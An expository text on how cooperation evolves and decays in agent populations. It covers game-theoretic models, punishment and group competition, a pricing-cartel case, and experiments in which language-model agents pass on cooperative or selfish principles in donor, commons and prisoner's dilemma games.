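Once every agent in a population cooperates, they all earn the same, so agents can no longer use payoffs to decide whom to copy. Their principles can still change by chance, and some of these changes make the population vulnerable to the next defector. This vulnerability doesn't show in the scores, because every agent keeps earning 2 per trade until the defector arrives.

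### How the defences wear away

Suppose a population consists entirely of conditional cooperators, and a copying error removes the check from one agent's program, turning it into an unconditional cooperator. It still earns 2 per trade, since there are no defectors to exploit it. Other agents have no reason to copy it or avoid copying it, so the share of unconditional cooperators changes only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of a hundred, the descendants of one such error have about one chance in fifty of becoming a majority before dying out. If these errors keep occurring, the descendants of one will eventually become a majority.

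Let *u* be the share of unconditional cooperators, with conditional cooperators making up the rest. A single defector earns 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional one, an average of 3*u* + (1 − *u*) = 1 + 2*u*. Everyone else earns 2, so the defector does better once *u* exceeds one half.

The threshold is lower in repeated games if matches are short. When tit for tat replaces the conditional cooperator, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 44% in ten-round matches, and 25% in three-round matches.

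Back in the one-shot game, the defectors' success doesn't last if some conditional cooperators remain. Defectors earn more than conditional cooperators only while unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones, and exploitation reduces the number of unconditional cooperators. To see how bad the outbreak gets, let *x* be the number of unconditional cooperators for each conditional one, and *y* the number of defectors for each conditional cooperator. Under the replicator equation, *x* + *y* − ln *x* stays constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. Defectors stop gaining on conditional cooperators when *x* has fallen to 1. They still earn more than unconditional cooperators, though, so their share of the population keeps growing until *x*(*x* + *y*) has fallen to 1. For a very large population and a tiny number of defectors at the start, this gives:

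| Unconditional cooperators when defectors arrive | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators after the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 5% | 38% |
| **80%** | 49% | 7% |
| **90%** | 81% | 0.1% |
| **99%** | 99% | Almost none |

An early outbreak of defection does little damage and restores the population's defences, but a late one is dangerous. In the last row, a population of a hundred would have about one conditional cooperator left at the peak. If that agent happens to copy a defector, no remaining principle could bring cooperation back.

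The stability of cooperation also depends on which kinds of errors occur. Many simulations assume that a mutation is equally likely to turn a principle into any other. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with other plausible ones in two standard models, one of reciprocity and one of punishment, and cooperation fell in both. In software, it is much easier to delete a check by accident than to write one, so errors will tend to produce unconditional cooperators.

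A designer can counter the drift by permanently keeping a few defectors in the population. Suppose one conditional cooperator in a thousand loses its check each round, and agents copy in proportion to the payoff difference, at the rate of one third used earlier. With defectors held at 2% of the population, unconditional cooperators settle at about 15% of all cooperators. With defectors at 0.5%, they settle at 60%, which is over the threshold. At 2%, defectors reduce a conditional cooperator's earnings by only 1%, but they take a cap from every unconditional cooperator they meet.

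### What reciprocal cooperators add

Reciprocal cooperators stop the drift more directly. An unconditional cooperator earns nothing when it meets a reciprocal cooperator, whereas a conditional cooperator earns 2. If reciprocal cooperators make up 5% of the population, unconditional cooperators earn 0.1 less per trade than conditional ones, five times the gap when defectors make up 2%. Conditional cooperators lose nothing, since they trade with reciprocal cooperators on fair terms.

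Reciprocal cooperators also become more common when they are needed. In a population without defectors they average 2 + *u*, so any rise in unconditional cooperators helps them spread. But once the unconditional cooperators have gone, reciprocal and conditional cooperators both earn 2, and their shares drift too. The two can coexist for a long time, until the last reciprocal cooperator disappears by chance and unconditional cooperators can drift upwards again. Danielson's later work also pointed to mixed populations, in which reciprocal cooperators stabilise cooperation without eliminating the other types.

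The protection matters even more if reading a partner lowers an agent's payoff. Agents then gain by no longer checking their partners, so unconditional cooperators don't spread by drift alone. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that face a single game, where a penalty on complexity favours a simple strategy with a fixed action. If reading lowers the payoff by 0.1, as in the earlier example, reciprocal cooperators cancel the advantage of not reading once they exceed 5% of the population.

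The main harm falls on generous agents and their owners, which is why Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". There is also a practical problem when a reciprocal cooperator mistakes a conditional cooperator for an unconditional one and tries to exploit it. If the conditional cooperator reads the reciprocal cooperator correctly, it defects too, and both earn 1 instead of 2. A designer who can't make principles easy to read may do better with a small, controlled supply of plain defectors, which don't need to read other agents.

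### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Decay, invasion and recovery can repeat indefinitely. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit for tat. The model had a finite population, occasional mutations between strategies, and a slightly lower payoff for tit for tat because it is more complicated.

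Universal defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning the only state in which any agent that switched would be worse off. The classical theory, which assumes an infinitely large population, would lead one to expect the population to end there. Instead it went round in a cycle. The payoffs for ten-round matches of the cap exchange show why each stage gives way to the next:

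1. Among defectors, tit for tat does better once it exceeds a ninth of the population. A few newcomers can reach that share by luck.
2. Among tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns 20 per match. Tit for tat earns 20 minus the cost of its complexity, so unconditional cooperation can slowly take over.
3. Among unconditional cooperators, a defector earns 30 per match while the others earn 20. Defection takes over quickly.

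Surprisingly, the population could spend nearly all its time at tit for tat, because the stages differ in length. Suppose a tit-for-tat newcomer has a 4% chance of taking over a population of defectors, an unconditional cooperator has a 1% chance of taking over tit-for-tat players, and a defector has a 50% chance of taking over unconditional cooperators. If the right kind of newcomer arrives equally often at each stage, the average waits are 25, 100 and 2 arrivals. The population then spends 79% of its time at tit for tat, even though tit for tat never becomes permanent.

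Errors speed up the second stage. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives the example of a hundred agents who all defect. A single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% if payoffs made no difference. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, unconditional cooperators can easily invade, because they avoid the long run of retaliation that two tit-for-tat players fall into after one mistaken move.

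Cycles can also appear where the standard equations predict that they will die away. In some models, the swings in a very large population would shrink until it settled into a steady mixture of principles. In a finite population, chance keeps disturbing that mixture. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) shows that these random disturbances can build up into regular swings between cooperation and defection. The size of the swings depends partly on how agents update their principles, so the choice of copying rule still matters after cooperation has spread.

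With more principles, the pattern can be much less regular. *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) studied simple strategies that respond only to the outcome of the previous round. In some mixtures, the level of cooperation jumped up and down with no apparent pattern. Generous tit for tat, which forgives some defections, made the steady periods longer.

Agents that invade a cooperative population are sometimes harmless. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* examines a game in which the partners take turns to move. Tit for tat can invade a population that plays the strategy called Forgiver, but it can't take over because it does badly against copies of itself. Several cooperative strategies then coexist and together resist defectors. This result holds for a limited set of strategies. The same article cites a proof that in the ordinary repeated dilemma,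 where both players move at once, no strategy is safe from indirect invasion if every strategy is allowed. In an indirect invasion, one harmless newcomer spreads by chance, which allows another to invade.

The cycle that Imhof and colleagues found also depends partly on their list of strategies, which included tit for tat but no rule that does the opposite. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends that modellers choose strategies without bias and keep them equally demanding to compute. Testing stability against two or three hand-picked invaders shows only whether the resident principle resists those invaders, so a designer should at least add every version of that principle with one condition removed or reversed.

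### When cooperators compete with one another

Defectors can make cooperation unstable, but so may competition between different kinds of reciprocal cooperator, which Danielson (2002) examined in *Competition among cooperators*. He started from the economist David Levine's argument that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments, and that people also seem to care how altruistic their opponents are.

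Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had turned this into a general account of preferences that could survive evolution. Each agent *i* has a level of altruism, *α*ᵢ, and a sensitivity to how altruistic its partner is, *λ*ᵢ. When it deals with agent *j*, it gives *j*'s payoff this weight compared with its own:

(*α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ(*α*ⱼ − *α*ᵢ)) / (1 + *λ*ᵢ)

Handing over a cap lowers Rose's payoff by 1 and raises Bill's by 2, so she does it if her weight on his payoff is more than 0.5. If her altruism is 0.9 and her sensitivity is 0, she hands over caps to everyone. If her sensitivity is 0.5, her weight is 0.6 for a partner as altruistic as herself and 0.3 for a completely selfish one, so she hands over a cap only to the first. She is then a conditional cooperator, although her program contains only preferences and no rule about when to cooperate.

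Many reciprocal preferences of this kind pass the evolutionary test. Sethi and Somanathan suspected that fewer would survive if they had to compete with each other. Danielson tested this with agent-based models in which agents with different reciprocal preferences played a variety of games. He confirmed that reciprocity was necessary for the best level of cooperation, but found it was not sufficient. Three patterns kept populations from settling into the best outcome, and the cap exchange can illustrate how each might arise.

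The first was a race to what Danielson called the "moral high ground". Suppose every agent has a sensitivity of 4, Rose's altruism is 0.9 and Bill's is 0.2. By the formula, Bill's weight on Rose's payoff is 0.6, so he hands over his cap. Her weight on his is −0.38, so she keeps hers and would give up a little of her own payoff to reduce his. Rose ends up with both caps because she is more altruistic than Bill. Agents that copy high scorers will then copy Rose's altruism, but two agents like Rose give each other's payoffs a weight of only 0.18, so they don't trade.

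Danielson also found unstable cycles in which preferences kept changing. Neutral drift could produce them here too. When everyone's altruism is 0.9, agents with a sensitivity of 0.5 and agents with a sensitivity of 0 cooperate in every trade and earn the same. Sensitivity can therefore drift down to 0, leaving a population that cooperates with anybody and that selfish agents can exploit.

The third pattern, a hierarchy in which some cooperators exploited others, appeared when Danielson gave the agents reciprocal mechanisms. Tennenholtz's lopsided equilibrium is similar. Bill accepts Rose keeping her cap one time in four because he would do worse without the trade, and he may be able to impose the same terms on an agent more accommodating than he is. Together Rose and Bill earn 3.75, compared with 4 from fair trade.

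Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interaction built on it is likely to be complex, less than optimal and resistant to change. The CoMSES catalogue of computational models records that he used JScheme, a version of Scheme, but lists no published code, so anyone who wants to know how often each pattern appears, or which payoffs produce it, would have to rebuild the models. Designers can still learn from them to check how the gains are distributed as well as how often agents cooperate, because in a population with a hierarchy, nearly every trade may go through while some agents do most of the giving.

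### Punishing defectors

A conditional cooperator already punishes defectors by refusing to trade, and it loses nothing by doing so in the one-shot dilemma. Punishment is harder in a larger group, because withholding a contribution to a public good also hurts the other contributors. Fining the defector is one alternative, but somebody has to bear the expense of imposing the fine.

In the norms game from Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), each of twenty players had a level of boldness, which determined how readily they defected, and a level of vengefulness, the probability that they punished a defection they saw. When a player defected, they gained 3 points and each of the other nineteen players lost 1. Each punishment took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

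Even mild vengefulness can deter defection. If each of the 19 other players has a 50% chance of seeing a defection and a 10% chance of then punishing it, a defector gains 3 points but can expect 0.95 punishments, which take away about 8.6. Boldness therefore fell at first in the simulations. But a player who leaves the punishing to others saves 2 points each time and is equally protected, so vengefulness fell next, and then boldness could return. The five runs each lasted a hundred generations and ended at different points in this process. In one of them, the norm had collapsed.

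Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone they saw letting a defection pass. Leaving punishment to others was no longer an advantage, and all five runs ended with high vengefulness and little boldness. This result depended on the assumption that the same level of vengefulness governed both kinds of punishment, so a player couldn't punish defectors while sparing those who failed to punish. A designer can write both kinds of punishment into one rule, but agents that borrow parts of programs can separate them again.

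The result is also fragile. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and got the opposite outcomes when they ran it for longer, changed some parameters slightly or replaced arbitrary assumptions. The original five runs of a hundred generations were too few to show that the norm would last.

Punishment has one advantage over generosity. An unconditional cooperator gives something up in every trade, however rare defectors are, but a punisher does so only when there is somebody to punish. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) used this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* to explain how punishment could evolve in groups too large for ordinary altruism. When defectors are rare, punishers are only slightly worse off than cooperators who don't punish, and weak competition between groups can make up for the difference. However, when there are no defectors at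 all, the willingness to punish doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can disappear through drift, just as the conditional cooperator's check can.

Defectors also benefit from punishing other defectors, since that leaves more cooperators for them to exploit. The presence of punishers therefore doesn't show that a population is cooperative.

A more basic problem with punishment is that it works equally well for any norm, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups." Suppose ten agents have a norm that each must throw away 1 unit of payoff every round, which benefits nobody. If an agent refuses, each of the other nine spends 0.05 to fine it 0.2, so it saves 1 but loses 1.8. An agent that doesn't join in the fining receives the same fines, so it saves 0.05 but loses 1.8. Every agent therefore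 does best to comply and to punish, and the population keeps throwing away ten units a round.

The arithmetic of fines is the same whether or not a norm requires agents to contribute to something useful. Stability therefore shows only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that strategies that don't cooperate can also be stable in repeated play, even without fines. To find out whether a norm is worth keeping, a builder has to compare what the agents earn under it with what they would earn under another.

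### Combining repeated trade with competition between groups

If several norms are stable, competition between groups might favour the more productive ones. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by simulating repeated interaction and group competition separately and then together. They wanted to explain why people cooperate with strangers they meet only once.

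In their game, two players each receive an endowment. The first may transfer any part of it to the second, who receives double the amount, and the second may then do the same in return. A principle consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer. Each group had 24 members, 8 or 16 of whom moved to other groups each generation.

#### Repeated interaction alone

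With a hundred interactions per pair, cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues restricted the possible principles to always giving more than one had received, always giving less, and exact reciprocity. When they also allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, giving more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Raising the number of interactions to a thousand made little difference, and cooperation still didn't last when they quadrupled the transfers instead of doubling them.

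The cause was again drift. When everyone transfers the full 10 units, differences in how agents would respond to a smaller transfer don't affect payoffs. Suppose Bill then starts holding back 1 unit each time. If Rose responds by holding back 0.6, he loses 1.2 after doubling, for a net loss of 0.2. If she holds back only 0.4, he loses 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. A population can drift from the first response to the second while every transfer remains at 10. In the simulations, ambiguous strategies then invaded. Strategies that always gave less than they had received then replaced them.

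Agents that negotiate quantities or prices can behave ambiguously in this sense, but two agents exchanging whole caps can't, because each either hands over its cap or doesn't. A designer who has tested a principle only in the two-move game should therefore test it again with partial cooperation before releasing it into a market.

#### Group competition alone

Competition between groups also failed to support cooperation in most conditions. It worked only if few members migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and members played and competed to reproduce before anyone moved away. If members migrated between the game and the contest between groups, those who left cooperative groups took their gains with them, and their old group was no stronger for having cooperated. Cooperative groups also lost much of their advantage if they mostly competed against other cooperative groups.

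#### Both together

When repeated interaction and competition between groups operated together, cooperation within groups often spread and lasted in conditions where each mechanism had failed alone. This happened even when every agent started out selfish. Repeated interaction made cooperation possible but fragile, and competition removed groups where cooperation had begun to decay. The groups didn't have to differ much. Only about 4% to 7% of the variation in principles was between groups, less than the cultural variation between countries in the World Values Survey.

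Efferson and colleagues compared the simulations with the behaviour of Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, who played the game once, with a member of either their own group or the other. People paired within their own group began with high transfers and tended to respond with more than they had received, while those paired with the other group began low and tended to respond with less. Of the three simulated scenarios, only the combination reliably predicted this pattern.

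The experiment can't show how the pattern arose, since the researchers inferred its evolutionary history from present behaviour. The simulations also describe births and migration rather than agents that copy one another's programs, so they are better grounds for an experiment with software agents than for a conclusion about them. A builder could have agents trade repeatedly on separate platforms, let successful platforms attract or replace others, and remove each of the two conditions in turn to see whether cooperation survives. The design would need to prevent agents from taking their platform's gains elsewhere just before the platforms compete.

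### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

The remedy that worked best in those simulations also produced agents that cooperated with their own group but not with outsiders. An observer who looked only at trades within a group would not see this difference.

Cooperation can harm outsiders who take no part in the game. In 2016 the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority found that two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK website. The agreement lasted from 2011 to 2014, and the companies used automatic repricing software to carry it out. GB eye reported the cartel and escaped a penalty, while the authority fined Trod £163,371. The case shows that cooperation between trading programs can persist for years at customers' expense. It doesn't show that programs will discover collusion by copying, because people made this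 agreement and the software only applied it.

A simplified version of such a market is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sellers can each buy posters for £4, and ten customers will each buy one at the lowest price offered. If both sellers charge £8, they share the customers and make £20 each. If one cuts its price to £7, it sells all ten posters and makes £30, while the other makes nothing. If both charge £7, they make £15 each. Cooperation means keeping the price at £8, and a conditional cooperator would do so with any seller that did the same.

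Rose and Bill create value by exchanging caps, because each cap is worth more to its new owner. The two sellers earn £10 more between them by cooperating, but their customers pay £10 more. A simulation that records only the sellers' payoffs can't distinguish these cases. Its builder has to include the customers and count what they pay, even though the customers have no principle for anyone to copy.

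The measures that protect a good norm would also protect a norm among sellers of keeping prices high. A permanent supply of defectors would keep the sellers alert to price cuts, and fines would discourage price-cutting. These measures would keep out the seller who would have sold the poster for £7.

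## Running the process with language models

A language model can follow a principle written in ordinary words, such as "hand over your cap to anyone who handed theirs over last time". The designer puts the principle in the model's prompt, the text a model reads before it responds, and the model uses the principle to choose each move. If Bill's agent does well, the designer can copy its principle into the prompt of Rose's agent without changing the model that runs it.

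Agents can do more with a principle written in ordinary language than with one written as a program. They can state it to a partner that doesn't read code. A newcomer can take a successful agent's principle as advice and adapt it. A group can vote on a wording and give the winner to every member. A model can also criticise its own principle and rewrite it before using it.

Text is less exact than code, though. If a principle recommends a "moderate" gift, agents may interpret the word differently and give different amounts. A principle may also contain instructions that never apply, which agents copy along with the rest.

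### One generation of the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built a population in which principles spread as advice. The agents play a donor game, in which a donor gives up any share of its resources it chooses and a recipient receives twice that amount. The recipient can't return the favour in the same round, so the donor gains only if other agents learn of its gift and treat it well later, a mechanism game theorists call indirect reciprocity.

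Twelve agents, all running on the same model, make up a generation:

1. Each agent reads the rules, reasons briefly and writes its principle in one sentence.
2. Each starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds the computer pairs the agents, making six donors and six recipients. Donors become recipients in the next round, and recipients become donors.
3. Before deciding, a donor reads its own principle, how much both agents own, and a short record. The record shows what share the recipient gave away in the previous round and to whom, what share that agent had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.
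4. The agents then play a second game from the start, so that everyone is a recipient in the final round once. Receiving last is an advantage, because the recipient never has to give again.
5. The six agents with the highest average results survive and keep their principles. Six newcomers read the survivors' principles and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a principle of their own.

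The process runs for ten generations. In one example from the instructions, a donor with 74 units meets a recipient with 56, who gave away 60% in the previous round. If the donor gives up half, it keeps 37 units and the recipient ends up with 130.

Suppose Rose raises her gift by one percentage point of her resources and is a recipient in the next round. If her donor owns as much as she did and also gives one point more, she gets back twice what she gave up. Ignoring later rounds, she gains as long as such donors respond to each extra point with more than half a point of their own.

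The length of the record matters because a refusal to give can be fair or unfair. If Bill gives nothing to an agent who has never given anything, a donor who sees only Bill's last move will think he is selfish, while a donor who also sees how Bill's partner had behaved can recognise that he had a reason. Earlier theorists found eight kinds of norm that keep indirect reciprocity stable when reputations are simply good or bad, and all of them excuse such refusals. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single step, cooperation grew less in one model's populations and did not grow in another's.

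The simulation supplies this record, which is always accurate. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* points out that decentralised systems may not have a central source like this, and studies gossip instead.

Each agent must meet some partners more than once, because it plays twelve rounds and, since the roles alternate, can meet only the six agents in the opposite role. Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity. The error probably matters little, because a donor's instructions don't list its own past dealings.

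### Three models, fifteen runs

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the agents' average resources at the end of the game. Gifts double in value and recipients can pass them on, so this figure rises steeply with generosity. The table shows the result if every donor always gives the same share, calculated from the rules:

| Share given by every donor | Average resources after twelve rounds |
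|---|---|
| **0%** | 10 |
| **50%** | 394 |
| **80%** | About 5,400 |
| **100%** | 30,720 |

A moderate difference in generosity can therefore look like an enormous difference in wealth.

The process ran five times with each of three models. Average resources clearly grew over the generations only with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, they grew in several runs and then collapsed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, they declined very slightly in all five runs. In each model's best run, the average share donated grew by 4.35% a generation for Claude and by 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

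Even Claude's populations established cooperation in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a population is bound to end in mutual defection. This would fit the earlier finding that conditional cooperation needs a minimum number of followers to spread. But even if first-generation generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would have had the three highest figures by chance one time in ten.

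The principles became longer as agents passed them on. In the first generation, one Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40% and then match the average of the donations in the record. By the tenth, another opened with 62% and used a formula that weighted the three recorded donations separately, gave less to stingy recipients and added a small random adjustment. It also planned to give more near the end of the game, but agents didn't know when the game would end, so this clause had no effect. GPT-4o's principles also became more complicated, but its agents became more cautious. One in the first generation opened with 20%, and one in the tenth opened with 6%.

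In Claude's best run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in GPT-4o's best run they were often less generous. Rewriting the advice may therefore have changed how much the agents cooperated, in addition to any effect of selection.

### Paying to punish

In a second version, a donor could also punish the recipient by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude's populations ended up richer on average, and more of their runs succeeded. GPT-4o's populations changed little. Gemini's became much poorer because its agents punished in 14.29% of their encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude.

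Claude's improvement is hard to attribute to punishment itself, because a rate of 0.06% amounts to only about four punishments in 7,200 encounters. That total covers five runs of ten generations, with two games per generation, twelve rounds per game and six pairs per round. The instructions' warning that others might punish them may have discouraged agents from being stingy. The difference may also be luck, because Claude's results varied widely between runs without punishment.

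All three models date from 2024, and their ranking is a poor guide to later models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in May 2026. He used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the change of game may partly explain the reversal.

### Learning from others or voting

Agents in the donor game learn from successful predecessors, but they never decide anything together. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested both social learning and collective decision-making in one population. Their agents harvest a shared resource that regrows. Piatti and colleagues had told the agents in the fishing game how their harvest affects the stock and their future returns, but these agents have to find out from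 experience.

Each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into harvesting. Its catch depends on that effort and how much of the resource is left. It uses up a fixed amount to stay alive and starves if its savings run out, so taking too little can be as dangerous as taking too much. It can also give up some of its savings to punish another agent. It then reads what a few others did and earned, proposes a one-sentence norm and votes on the proposals. The winning norm goes into every agent's prompt for the next round.

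Gupta and colleagues first tried the system with simple rule-based agents, which copied the effort and beliefs of high scorers under the Fermi rule. Cooperation lasted longer with punishment and declined quickly when the researchers switched punishment off after fifteen rounds. The language-model agents read about others' results and drew their own conclusions instead of copying anyone's principle directly.

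To separate the effects of learning and voting, Gupta and colleagues ran three of the language models without one or both. The table gives the average number of rounds before the resource collapsed or an agent starved. Runs lasted fifty rounds at most. The three reduced versions are their figures, and the figure for the complete system follows from their overall average of 21.0:

| | No vote | Vote on a norm |
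|---|---|---|
| **Agents don't see others' results** | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| **Agents see others' results** | 17.6 | About 23.0 |

Voting made a large difference. Seeing others' results added little on its own and seems to have reduced the benefit of voting. One likely reason is that overharvesting agents look successful until the resource runs out, so agents that copy them hasten the collapse. Voting alone worked especially well in populations that began with selfish instructions. These populations lasted 38.2 rounds on average.

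The process didn't help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's populations lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3. In the complete system, when the resource regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1's populations often reached the fifty-round limit. They changed their norms as conditions changed, cautiously raising the target for effort after round 40. GPT-4o's populations kept almost the same target throughout and lasted about thirty rounds. Some populations of smaller models that started out altruistic starved because they kept harvesting too little.

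### Copying the attitude behind a principle

Selection can also act on the prompt that produced a principle rather than on the principle's text. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete principles for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that the format of the prompt affected whether aggressive or cooperative principles did better. Zúñiga Bolívar followed their method in the tournaments described earlier, in which twelve agents replaced one another until all had the same attitude.

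In these simulations, an agent draws one of the 25 principles that the model wrote for the agent's attitude before each match. Successful agents pass on their attitudes, but the principles never change, and no agent reads another's. The simulations therefore show which attitude would spread if users copied one another's instructions, but not how a principle might improve as agents pass it on.

The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the models received a plain prompt. The figures for the two oldest models come from the 2025 work by way of Zúñiga Bolívar, and those for the last four from his August 2026 study of Chinese models:

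| Model | Four of twelve aggressive at the start | Eight of twelve | Eight of twelve, with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected by chance** | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 36% | 63% |
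| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 8% | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted aggression better than their predecessors. With errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an update doesn't necessarily improve every kind of stability.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour here. From an equal start, the aggressive attitude took over in an average of 5% of runs both for the four Chinese models and for the four newer Western ones. The differences within each set were larger, even between Google's two models. The comparison between the sets is rough, because one model translated all the Chinese models' principles into code but not the Western models'. The differences among the Chinese models are better established,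 because when Zúñiga Bolívar had a second model translate a tenth of their principles again, no model's share of aggressive takeovers changed by more than four points.

Principles that are worded differently may vary little in how they play. With the plain prompt, the 25 principles Qwen3-Max wrote for any one attitude all cooperated at the same rate. Its aggressive principles cooperated only by accident. They did badly while cooperative agents could sustain cooperation among themselves, but took over in most runs once errors disrupted it. Selection needs differences in how the principles play, so a designer should compare their play as well as count the different texts.

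#### When a model rewrites its own principle

Zúñiga Bolívar also had each model criticise and rewrite its principles before the tournament. This narrowed the earnings gap between aggressive and cooperative agents in all eight models he tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive agents earned 61% as much as cooperative ones before the rewriting and 91% afterwards. When aggressive agents made up eight of the twelve agents at the start, their share of takeovers rose from 12% to 59%.

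He warns that rewriting may make aggressive principles more competitive, but the payoffs suggest this is less worrying for Claude. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 3 points a round and mutual defection earns 1. When two aggressive Claude agents met, they each earned 1.00 before the rewriting and 2.43 afterwards, so they had largely stopped defecting against each other. A population in which this "aggressive" attitude had taken over would still cooperate much of the time.

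The opposite happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the dilemma as an ordinary situation, the model's aggressive attitude took over in 65% of the runs that began with eight aggressive agents. Those agents earned only 1.29 from one another, so the takeovers destroyed most of the gains from cooperation. Judging such a simulation requires looking at how the winners treat each other, because their label may be a poor guide to their behavior.

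### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

The donor game and the prisoner's dilemma bring agents together in pairs. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied dilemmas that involve a whole group. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write principles with either a collective or a selfish attitude and then turn them into programs. Each model produced 512 programs per attitude for each of three games:

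- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions double in value, and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players contribute. Those who don't contribute keep an extra unit.
- In the shared resource game, each player takes a full or a half portion of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes half, the stock never declines. If everyone takes a full portion in the first round, nothing is left.

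A game lasts twenty rounds, and players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

The population represents 512 people who use AI assistants. After playing four games, each user compares results with one randomly chosen user and may copy that user's choice of model and attitude. A user who switches gets a new program from the matching set, not the other user's program, because Willis and colleagues assumed that people would tell each other which assistant they use and how satisfied they are, but wouldn't know its code. They ran the process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

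The results at the end were much worse in large groups. Welfare here is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

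Copying successful users led large groups to behave selfishly in all three games. Willis and colleagues conclude that systems with many such agents need reputations, communication or limits on what agents may do.

#### Was it group selection?

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept cooperation going in groups of four. By chance, some small groups contain only collective users. These groups do well, and others copy their members. If 40% of the population is collective, a collective user will have three partners who are also collective in about 6% of games. In a group of 64, users practically never find themselves with only collective partners.

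One of their own checks makes this explanation less convincing. They repeated the process with sixteen games per generation instead of four, so that each user's result depended less on luck with any one group. If lucky groups had sustained the collective attitude, its share should have declined. In groups of four, it stayed at 40% in the public goods game and changed only from 18% to 19% and from 56% to 54% in the other two games. The groups also dissolved after every game, whereas those in the simulations by Efferson and colleagues stayed together long enough to compete with one another.

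The payoffs may be another reason. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a unit gets back two units divided by the number of players. In a group of four that is half a unit, so the player loses half a unit by contributing. In a group of 64 the player gets back only 0.03 units and loses 0.97. Retaliation is also harder in larger groups. When one of four players defects, each of the others sees one defector among three players and may well defect in response. In a group of 64, a single defector hardly changes what the others observe.

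Copying selected among models as well as attitudes. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, divided almost equally between the collective and selfish versions. Gemini's selfish programs limited their use of the resource enough for small groups to do well with any mixture of the two. But in groups of 64, even a group with only Gemini's collective programs reached just about half of the best possible welfare. The attitude a user copied therefore didn't reliably predict how the assistant would behave.

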